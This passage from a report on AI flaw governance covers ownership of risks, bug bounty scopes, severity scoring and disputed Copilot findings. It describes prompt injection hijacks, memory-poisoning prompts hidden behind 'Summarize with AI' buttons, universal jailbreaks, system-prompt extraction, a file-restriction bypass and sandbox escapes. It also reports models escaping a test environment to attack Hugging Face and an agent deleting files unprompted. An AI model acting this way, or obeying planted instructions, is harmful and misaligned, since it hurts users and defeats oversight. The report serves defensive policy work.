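OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), is looser. It describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework made reviewing each covered deployment one of the group's duties. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise that framework, so the change in wording may reflect a new procedure or just a less careful summary.

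The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s section on the allocation of responsibility assigns it to companies rather than to teams. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European code. Readers have to consult the Preparedness Framework for more detail. OpenAI also maintains separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, but it doesn't state publicly which applies to an event that is both, such as an agent breaking into another company's server.

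Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, assigns a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, oversee how the company carries out the policy, and interpret it where it is unclear. The officer and the CEO together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

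Those two signatures are not enough if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models already pose similar risks. In that case, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive. The policy also protects staff who report possible breaches of it, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one member of the board. The policy doesn't set out what happens if the CEO and the officer disagree.

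Both companies' policies concern catastrophic risk. Anthropic notes that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. The catastrophic-risk policies therefore specify who would accept the risk of a model that helps to make biological weapons, but not who accepts the risk that an assistant will leak a customer's files. There are far more flaws of the second sort. The bounty rules that Google and Microsoft publish, described earlier, specify which reports qualify, but not who accepts the risk when a report doesn't qualify.

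### The European code and the three lines of defence

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security includes a commitment on responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, divides this subject into defining responsibilities, allocating appropriate resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

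A company that signs the code has to assign four jobs. Someone owns and manages the risks, including the response to serious incidents. Someone else supports and monitors that work. Internal or external reviewers provide assurance by independently checking that the arrangements are adequate, and a board or similar body oversees the whole. The resources part covers money, computing power, staff and access to information. In a healthy risk culture, employees can, for example, challenge a decision without retaliation.

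These jobs closely resemble the "three lines of defence", a model that banks and other large firms have long used to manage risk. The first line is the people who run the business and own the risks it creates. The second, typically a risk or compliance department, sets rules for the first and challenges its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

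An AI developer's teams don't fit neatly into these lines. An alignment team that trains a model is doing first-line work, but if it also judges whether the model is safe to release, it is acting as the second line and reviewing its own work. A security team has the same problem when it both builds a test environment and certifies that nothing can escape from it. A company could fix this without creating a new department by having a different group, with a different manager, judge the result.

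To address this problem, the code allows a company to meet the commitment by giving the support-and-monitoring job to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Anthropic's earlier appointments would have fitted that option awkwardly. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024 before the code existed, announced that the post of Responsible Scaling Officer had passed from the company's chief technology officer, Sam McCandlish, to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. A senior scientist can understand the evidence and has the standing to stop a project, but he also has research of his own that a stop would delay. Anthropic could still give the code's monitoring job to somebody else.

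For a single flaw, the three lines mainly help by separating the person who accepts a risk from the person who checks that acceptance. They help less in deciding whether security or alignment should fix a jailbreak, since a fix by either team would be first-line work.

### When a team disappears

Even a well-designed matrix goes out of date when the company reorganises. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

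Neither account disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle risks by subject. Constantin argues that no single team has a complete view of the risks any more. OpenAI could answer that Jain does. But a head of safety has many other duties, and receiving three sets of conclusions is different from having a team whose job is to look for risks that none of them covers.

Some failures fall between teams. Weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack required cybersecurity skill, but nobody had asked the models to carry it out. An expert on cyber risk and an expert on model behaviour could each have seen half of that problem and rated it tolerable.

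Governance documents can also go out of date when staff change roles. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the "Head of Preparedness" among those who may propose changes to it. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, says that Dylan Scandinaro, who led the disbanded team, is staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. If nobody takes over the rest of his old role, the framework will still give powers to a vacant post.

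Adnkronos lists Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as other teams that OpenAI had dissolved since 2024. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), citing the Financial Times, names the ethics chief, the chief futurist and a safety leader among recent departures. After such turnover, someone should go through the old team's open decisions and assign each one a new owner. Turnover doesn't prove that a duty has lapsed, and moving specialists closer to the engineers they advise can speed up their work.

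Responsibility for a risk can also shift without anyone losing a team. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks and said it would handle it through rules on model behaviour, bans on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A year later, the company included "harmful manipulation" as a category in the framework it wrote for regulators. That newer document refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment, but the procedure there is built around the tracked risks. The Safety Advisory Group still has some role in judging whether systemic risks are acceptable, but the two documents don't make clear who must sign off on the risk of manipulation.

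### Signs that nobody owns a flaw

Repeated rerouting is the easiest sign for an outsider to see that a failure has no owner. Kuszmar tried to contact OpenAI, was referred to Bugcrowd, and ended up at CERT/CC. One transfer may only correct a mistake. If a report comes back to a team that has already passed it on, the teams probably disagree about who owns it, and someone senior to both should decide that day. Staff can spot such cases by counting transfers. The report's age is less informative, because a hard problem can stay open for months even with a good owner.

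The phrase "known issue" with no name beside it is a warning sign inside the company, because knowing about a flaw is different from accepting it. A proper record would name the person who accepted the risk, explain why, and give a date or an event that reopens the question. OpenAI makes a similar commitment for systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it undertakes to document why a risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. The same practice would be useful for much smaller flaws. For example, a prompt injection that was tolerable when an assistant could only read email becomes a different risk once the assistant can also send it.

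It is also a bad sign when a fix needs another team's budget, because the flaw's owner may be unable to act even if everyone agrees on who that is. For example, OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If a safety team has to ask a research team to give up that much capacity, the research team can effectively accept the risk by declining, although nobody gave it that authority. Its refusal should go to the executive named in the matrix, who can either find the computing power or formally accept the risk.

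## Writing the scope of a bug bounty

An owner can only act on flaws that someone notices or reports. Whether outsiders report a flaw depends partly on the scope of the company's bug bounty, the published terms for what people may test and which findings earn money. A company that doesn't want to pay can instead publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which invites reports and sets rules for them. Researchers usually read the scope before they start work, so a badly worded exclusion can discourage reports without the company ever knowing.

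### What the scope has to settle

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's AI assistant, addresses most of the points that researchers and companies dispute. Copilot is in scope on its own websites, in the Edge browser, in Windows, in its phone apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram, and researchers must test it with a personal account. They must report flaws in an OpenAI model to OpenAI. That is reasonable, since Microsoft may be unable to retrain another company's model, but an outsider often can't tell whether a fault lies in the model or in what Microsoft built around it.

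The next part of the scope covers eligible and excluded flaws. Microsoft pays for vulnerabilities that demonstrably affect customers' security and that it rates at least moderate in severity. It excludes cases where a model only appears to run code, in addition to the exclusions for system prompts and self-inflicted prompt injection described earlier. It may also refuse reports in categories for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Researchers can't know what Microsoft is investigating, and a strict reader could apply that exclusion to almost any prompt injection.

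The evidence clause has a large effect on payment. Microsoft pays $30,000 for a complete report of a critical code-injection flaw and $3,000 for an incomplete one. It asks for a description of the attack, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the conversation ID, which a researcher gets by typing a command into the chat. The ID could help when staff can't reproduce the flaw.

Companies also need a way to receive reports that the bounty excludes. Microsoft takes content reports through the same portal as vulnerabilities, and the reporter chooses "AI derived harm" from the options for security impact. People don't have to search for a second address, but someone who has just read that content problems are not security vulnerabilities may not think to look for them under security impact.

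The reward table shows researchers which reports the company wants most. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", one of its AI-specific categories, compared with $30,000 for code injection of the same severity. Legal protection for researchers is in a separate document.

Microsoft has revised these terms 16 times since it launched the programme in October 2023. A scope therefore needs a visible date and a record of changes, so that someone who spent a month on a flaw can show it was eligible when they started.

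### A study of 264 vendors

Few AI companies have terms this detailed. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They drew the companies from nine product categories maintained by the research firm Gartner, including AI models, coding assistants and data-science platforms. They looked for a policy on each company's website, on bounty platforms and through search engines.

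Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, not even a security email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided what those 48 had written about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by subject. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and mostly agreed.

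They also counted how often policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. The table gives a selection.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

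These counts are so small that if three companies changed their minds about jailbreaks, a clear majority against paying would become a narrow majority in favour. They are still more reliable than the percentages in the study's text, which differ from one passage to another for harmful output and hallucination.

Vendors most readily accept flaws into a bug bounty's scope when the flaws are defined by a broken security guarantee, such as one customer being able to read another's data. They are much less willing to accept flaws defined by the content of an answer. Prompt injection falls in between, probably because its effects range from a silly reply to the theft of a user's email.

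Eight vendors explained an exclusion by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, the most common reason. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five cited problems with reproducing the flaw. Only two said they couldn't patch it. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

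- **Proactive** vendors (46) tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them actively encourage such reports, 29 just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight direct the reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent** vendors (115) have a channel but haven't updated their policies for AI.
- **Restrictive** vendors (103) either have no channel or refuse AI reports.

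"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, because it includes the 96 companies with no reporting channel, and only seven of its members explicitly refuse AI reports. A company that has never set up a security inbox hasn't necessarily decided anything about AI. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may also still act on AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code of their choice.

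The researchers also compared the policies with 320 public incidents from the AI Incident Database involving companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, and a journalist can see a chatbot's offensive answer more easily than a data leak that a company quietly fixed. The mismatch therefore reflects what the public notices more than where the most harm occurs. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track content problems through dedicated channels, but they don't conclude that companies should pay for content reports.

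The study covers policies up to August 2025, and several of the best-known ones have changed since. Microsoft removed "model manipulation" from its Copilot reward table that September, and Google moved reports of AI flaws into a new programme in October. OpenAI was one of the eight companies with a separate unpaid channel, but it now pays for some safety reports.

### OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks

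OpenAI excluded model safety issues from the security bounty it opened in 2023. It explains in the programme's policy that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. The policy rules out jailbreaks, hallucinations, and getting the model to "say bad things to you", unless the problem also has a verifiable security impact on a covered service. Researchers have to report the excluded issues through a feedback form, which pays nothing.

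The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened to the public in March 2026 pays for some of what the security bounty excludes. Its main category is prompt injection that reliably hijacks a victim's agent. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account suspensions and bans, which a trust-and-safety team would traditionally handle. Staff can move a report between the safety and security programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one needn't start again.

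The terms are less clear about misaligned behaviour. One category covers agents that take potentially harmful actions and doesn't mention an attacker. But ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that a flaw qualifies only if an attacker can abuse it to cause material harm. Someone whose agent deleted files unprompted could reasonably read the rules as either covering or excluding the incident.

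OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks from its public programme, but it pays for some of them privately. In July, it announced in *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026) that its biology bounty would become a permanent private programme, and it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. To win, a researcher has to defeat a fixed biosafety challenge. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

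In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks that worked in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. By mid-2025, the maximum reward had risen to $25,000. A comparison at that time by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, listed no such bounty at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

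Anthropic's programme now pays up to $35,000, but it focuses on biological questions. Staff grade the answers for detail and accuracy and pay on a sliding scale. A fixed set of questions gives everyone the same target and spares staff from arguing over whether an answer is dangerous enough. However, a method can fail on the biological questions and still produce good instructions for a chemical weapon. The person who found it would have to report it through another channel, probably without payment.

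### Google pays by result

In October 2023, Google published a table showing which attacks on its AI products qualified for its bug bounty. A prompt injection qualified if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the victim's account. Extracting training data qualified if it revealed sensitive, non-public information. Stealing a confidential model's exact weights qualified, but making an approximate copy did not. Jailbreaks and hallucinations in the user's own session were out of scope.

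Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI in the first year of its programme and paid over $50,000. About one in six led a product team to make changes, a rate similar to that across Google's bounties. This is modest evidence that AI reports can be as good as others, although the programme excluded jailbreaks.

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a dedicated AI reward programme that combined the reward tables for abuse and security. They explain that the feedback buttons for content problems capture the model version and the user's context, which safety teams use to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that there was no text box for describing the method. Google could add one and still collect the other data.

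The highest base reward in Google's new AI bug bounty is $20,000, for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Bonuses for report quality can bring the total to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

Even a specialist outlet's summary of these rules could mislead a researcher. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but also that Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data without approval. Prompt injection is a common way to do both. Google appears to pay for the result regardless of technique, so a researcher who read only the exclusions might withhold a valid report.

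### Testing the reasons for exclusion

OpenAI originally argued that model safety problems have no discrete fix. That matters if the company runs a bounty only to get a list of things to repair. But Anthropic also uses its programme to measure how well its safeguards hold up and whether its monitoring detects an attack. A universal jailbreak provides evidence about both, even if engineers can't fully prevent the next one. OpenAI's argument applies better to hallucinations, since the company learns very little from one more invented court case.

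A bounty can pay for jailbreaks even if, as Google argues, they affect only the user's own session. The biology bounties do this, and their fixed questions largely solve the problem of assessing the harm, at least on a narrow subject.

The volume of reports is the more serious objection. In January 2026 curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bounty after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that the Internet Bug Bounty also temporarily stopped taking submissions. Those programmes dealt with ordinary software, where it is usually easier to tell whether a flaw is real. A public bounty for every jailbreak would probably attract even more reports, making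 it even harder for Google to spot duplicates.

Companies can limit the volume of reports and still pay for some jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI do this by vetting applicants and paying mainly for universal methods. For security flaws, OpenAI now rewards better proof by paying extra for high-quality reports, and in November 2026 it raised its rewards to as much as $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). In one of OpenAI's illustrative examples, relayed by Clubic, a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account earns $51,577, almost the same as the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

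Critics of excluding such flaws from bounties reply that people who can't get paid for reporting them will either keep quiet or publish them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people already look for these flaws and share them on Twitter for fun. Anthropic seems to share the concern, since one of its aims is to provide a central, legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

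There is little evidence for this reply, because nobody can count the reports that people never wrote. Google saw a great deal of jailbreak research even though it paid for none, so money can't be the only motive. An open bounty also doesn't guarantee many good reports. The forum post's author counted only six flaws that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded, with a recent average payment of $250. The author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may be reluctant to pay.

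Paid programmes can also require secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication but otherwise claims to "buy bugs, not silence". Secrecy is sensible while a method still works, especially if it might work on other companies' models. After a fix, it mostly prevents other researchers and developers from learning from the flaw. A researcher who wants to publish may therefore turn down a paid programme and report the flaw through an unpaid channel, or not report it at all.

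The best compromise is to pay for methods that defeat safeguards against serious harm and to accept all other content reports without payment. The company still has to read the unpaid reports, because an ordinary user who would never apply to a private programme may find a dangerous jailbreak.

### Legal protection for researchers

Someone who tests a company's systems without permission may be breaking anti-hacking laws or the company's terms of use. Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who do this in good faith. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, says this policy "doesn't necessarily apply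 to all AI research".

HackerOne defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer to test for, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives racist answers is not obviously doing that. The dispute over whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability can therefore affect whether the person who finds one has legal protection.

In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research to close this gap. It covers tests of model behaviour, including attempts to bypass safeguards. Companies that adopt it commit not to sue, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. Adopting it doesn't change a programme's scope, so a researcher can be protected for work that earns no reward. New programmes get HackerOne's older security safe harbour by default, but companies have to opt in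 to the AI version.

Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. These protections didn't necessarily cover safety research. OpenAI's security policy extends safe harbour to research on model issues, though it offers no payment for reporting them. Anthropic's disclosure policy is narrower. According to CyberScoop, it defines good faith as testing information systems "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. Someone studying jailbreaks outside Anthropic's private programme can't be sure that this covers them.

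Researchers who expose flaws in AI systems may fear being banned as well as sued. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. In a talk on the same proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that some researchers fear hurting their chances of a job at those companies. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found no major developer that fully protected outside evaluators. This work predates HackerOne's AI safe harbour, which may have improved matters at companies that have adopted it.

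Two teams can also easily contradict each other over bans. The security team may promise safe harbour while the trust-and-safety team's filters close the researcher's account for typing what the research requires. GitHub, a code-sharing site, includes a limited exemption from its site policies in its safe harbour. Microsoft asks researchers to put "MSOBB" in the names of their test accounts where possible, which could help moderators recognise them. A company could use both measures, provided that trust-and-safety staff still check what marked accounts do, because an attacker could copy the label.

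Safe harbour binds the company that grants it, but not a prosecutor or the owner of another system that a researcher's test happens to reach. GitHub partly addresses this by sharing report details with an affected third party only after that party promises not to take legal action against the researcher.

### A model clause

A company with all three teams could start from something like this:

> This programme covers the products listed below. Test them only with your own accounts and data. We pay for any method, including prompt injection, that exposes or changes someone else's data or acts through their account. We pay for a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to at least eight of our ten test questions on weapons. We may pay for a report of an agent taking a seriously harmful action that nobody asked for, whether or not an attacker was involved. We do not pay for other harmful, false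 or offensive answers. Report them on the content form, which the trust-and-safety team reads. Send us the full conversation, the model's name, the date, how many times you tried and how many times you succeeded. If you use the wrong form, we will move your report and tell you who has it. We will not sue you, report you to the police or close your account for good-faith research under these rules, whether or not we pay for the result.

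People could still misread this clause. "Someone else's data" is meant to include the company's own secrets, such as model weights, but a researcher might think it covers only other customers' data. The part about agents could attract reports of minor errors, such as wrong bookings and misspelt emails, so the company should publish examples of what it considers seriously harmful.

The jailbreak test could exclude people who find a method by accident, because they won't have the ten questions and the company won't want to publish them. The company should let these people submit the method and have its own staff run the test. A reporter might also have a single answer containing a workable recipe for a nerve agent and send it to the content form because it falls short of eight answers. Trust-and-safety staff would then need a way to escalate it the same day, even if the company never pays for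 it.

A researcher could also misuse the promise in the last paragraph by taking it as permission to plant instructions on a public web page and see whose assistant follows them. The rule about using only one's own accounts and data is meant to prevent this, but the test could appear to comply because the researcher owns the page, even though the assistants belong to strangers. The company should add an explicit rule that nobody may run a test where another person's agent could encounter it.

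## Judging severity and settling disputed reports

A report within a programme's scope still needs a severity rating, which affects how soon staff fix the flaw and how much the finder earns. Many disputes start with this rating, because a finder and a company can agree on what happened but disagree about how much it matters.

### How security teams score a flaw

Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by the US non-profit FIRST. Intigriti, a bug bounty platform, says it is meant to help response teams calculate severity quickly. An assessor answers fixed questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or more is critical, 7 to 8.9 is high, 4 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower is low.

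CVSS version 3.1 has eight questions. Four concern the difficulty of the attack: whether it works over a network, whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether the victim has to do something such as click a link. The other four concern the damage: how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses, and whether the harm spreads beyond the component that has the flaw. For example, an attack scores 7.5 if it works easily over a network, needs no account or click, and exposes all the data but does no other damage. If the victim has to click, the score falls to 6.5.

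None of the questions covers how often the attack works. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, from the security company Tenable, describes a coding assistant that followed instructions hidden in a file's name, but not on every attempt. Tenable rated the flaw medium. An assessor using CVSS 3.1 can record unreliability only by marking the attack's complexity as high instead of low. That lowers the example's score from 7.5 to 5.9, whether the attack works nine times in ten or once in a hundred. Version 4.0 adds a question about what has to be in place before the attack can work, but it doesn't include a success rate either.

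CVSS also works poorly when the harm is in what the model says. Suppose anyone can use a jailbreak to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a nerve agent. If the assessor decides that confidentiality, integrity and availability are all intact, the score is 0. If the assessor agrees with Qi and colleagues that a jailbreak damages the integrity of the safeguard, and rates that damage as low, the score is 5.3. A jailbreak that makes the same chatbot swear would also get 5.3. CVSS 4.0 lets an assessor note a risk of injury, but this doesn't change the base score. Intigriti concludes that CVSS still suits many AI security findings, but that AI safety needs a customer-specific approach.

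### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft (2023) announced a classification for AI systems to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss the impact of a report. It has three categories and four ratings, which are low, moderate, important and critical. Microsoft treats the classification as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

| Flaw | What the attacker does | Rating |
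|---|---|---|
| **Inference manipulation** | | |
| Prompt injection | Gets the model to follow planted instructions | Critical if it takes another user's data or acts with their privileges without a click; important if it needs a click |
| Input perturbation | Alters an input so that the model misreads it | Same as prompt injection |
| **Model manipulation** | | |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data, the training code or the model's design | Critical if the model's output reaches or affects other users; low if it affects only the attacker |
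| **Inferential information disclosure** | | |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Moderate for confidential data, otherwise low |
| Property inference | Works out a sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate for confidential data, otherwise low |
| Attribute inference | Works out the missing details of a record | Important for confidential data, moderate for general, low for public |
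| Training data reconstruction | Recovers individual records | Important for confidential data, moderate for general, low for public |
| Model stealing | Copies the model's design or weights by querying it | Critical if they are confidential, important if general, low if public |
| Input extraction | Recovers what another user typed | Important for confidential data, otherwise low |
| System prompt extraction | Gets the model to reveal its standing instructions | Not in scope |

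Inference manipulation covers attacks on a single answer that leave the model unchanged. The severity rating depends on whose data or privileges the attacker gets and whether the victim has to click anything, not on how clever the prompt was.

Microsoft's "model manipulation" category covers attacks during training. If an attacker changes the weights after training, Microsoft applies its older definition of tampering. Microsoft gives poisoning its highest severity rating, while Red Hat gives malicious fine-tuning its lowest.

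In inferential information disclosure, the attacker learns a secret by questioning the model and reasoning from its answers. These answers are often uncertain, so Microsoft counts a flaw only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy, which it doesn't specify. Microsoft then rates the flaw mainly by how sensitive the information is, using data classes from its older classification for online services.

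If an attacker can only influence what the model says, Microsoft treats the report as a content problem and doesn't rate its severity. That is reasonable when a user makes a chatbot swear, but less satisfactory when the manipulated answer goes to someone else. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts that 31 companies had hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one of these buttons instructs the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft warns that this could bias advice on health and finance without the user knowing.

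These prompts steal no data, so someone reading the classification strictly would send them to the content queue. Another reader could argue that writing to a person's memory settings is an action taken with that person's privileges, which would make it an important vulnerability. Microsoft has put mitigations in place, but a report's rating still shouldn't depend on who reviews it.

### Must a hijack work half the time?

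To qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The bounty announcement doesn't set a number of trials.

Suppose a researcher tries a hijack 20 times and it works 11 times. The observed rate is 55%, but 20 trials are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A hijack with a true success rate of 40% would still work at least 10 times in about a quarter of such tests, and one with a true rate of 60% would work fewer than 10 times in about an eighth of them.

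A confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for counts of successes. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 11 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from about 34% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether the hijack meets OpenAI's 50% threshold. With 15 successes in 20, the lower end would be 53%, which is enough. If the hijack keeps working 55% of the time, a researcher would need about 400 trials to show that it meets the threshold, since 220 successes in 400 give an interval from 50.1% to 59.8%.

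Some attacks are reliable enough that none of this matters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent. The people who found it reported that it succeeded in all their repeated tests.

An attacker who can try many times doesn't need a hijack that works 50% of the time. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A hijack that works 5% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. An attacker who emails it to 1,000 people can expect about 50 successes.

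Real attempts aren't fully independent, since an email that fails against a filter will probably fail against it again. Repeated failures can also expose an attacker. Microsoft notes that determined attackers keep adjusting their prompts after a failure, and its Defender product flags injection attempts from a risky user, session or internet address. These flags are probably more useful against someone who keeps attacking one company than against someone who emails many strangers once each.

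The 50% rule saves staff time. The person checking a report needs two tries on average to see a hijack work if it succeeds 50% of the time, and 20 if it succeeds 5% of the time. Even 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 16%. OpenAI can reasonably use the rule to decide what it pays for, but it would be a poor way to decide what to fix, because a hijack that empties someone's mailbox one time in twenty is still serious. The severity rating should depend on how much harm one success does and how many attempts an attacker can make.

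### Russell's four findings

In January 2026, a dispute over Microsoft's Copilot became public. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, had reported four findings, and Microsoft had closed them because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by the blog HackingPassion. TecnetOne, a technology vendor, describes what he found:

- Direct and indirect prompt injection, which count as two findings, both exposed Copilot's system prompt.
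- Copilot refuses certain types of file, but Russell could encode a forbidden file as plain text, upload the text and rebuild the file inside the session.
- He could run commands in the isolated Linux environment, or sandbox, where Copilot executes code.

Microsoft told BleepingComputer that it had assessed the cases against its published criteria and found them out of scope, according to a Japanese-language account in Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026). Reasons for such a decision include that nobody crossed a security boundary, that the impact was limited to the finder's own environment, or that the exposed information was low-privilege and didn't count as a vulnerability. In the statement as relayed, Microsoft doesn't specify which reason applied to which finding.

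Other experts defended Microsoft, arguing that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejects the same inputs that Copilot accepts, so the fault must be in how Microsoft checks its inputs. If he is right about Claude, this is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be done. It doesn't answer Microsoft's own argument, because a flaw that a competitor has fixed may still hurt nobody except the person who exploits it.

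Microsoft's argument is stronger for some findings than for others. On the system prompt, TecnetOne cites OWASP's generative AI project, which holds that exposure isn't a vulnerability in itself. The risk comes when the prompt contains sensitive data, enforces a security policy, or helps someone get round a control. Microsoft can check this by reading its own prompt, but an outsider has to extract it first. 0din is stricter, calling extraction a "breach of confidentiality" that could reveal an organisation's strategy.

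The file upload is the hardest of Russell's findings for Microsoft to dismiss. TecnetOne says assistants such as Copilot restrict file types for security reasons. If the restriction exists to keep dangerous files away from Microsoft's systems, then Russell got past a security control, even though he did it in his own session. If it exists only because Copilot handles some files badly, he found a minor bug. The dispute can't be settled until Microsoft says what the restriction is for.

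A sandbox exists to contain whatever runs inside it, so running commands there doesn't by itself defeat it, but breaking out does. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an escape from Copilot's sandbox that received a CVE ID, the public identifier for a vulnerability, and a score of 8.8. However, Microsoft also patched a flaw in 2025 that let the Dutch company Eye Security run commands inside Copilot Enterprise's sandbox, according to *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (Windows Report, 2025). Those commands ran at system level, which may explain why Microsoft patched the flaw even though they ran inside the sandbox.

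### EchoLeak

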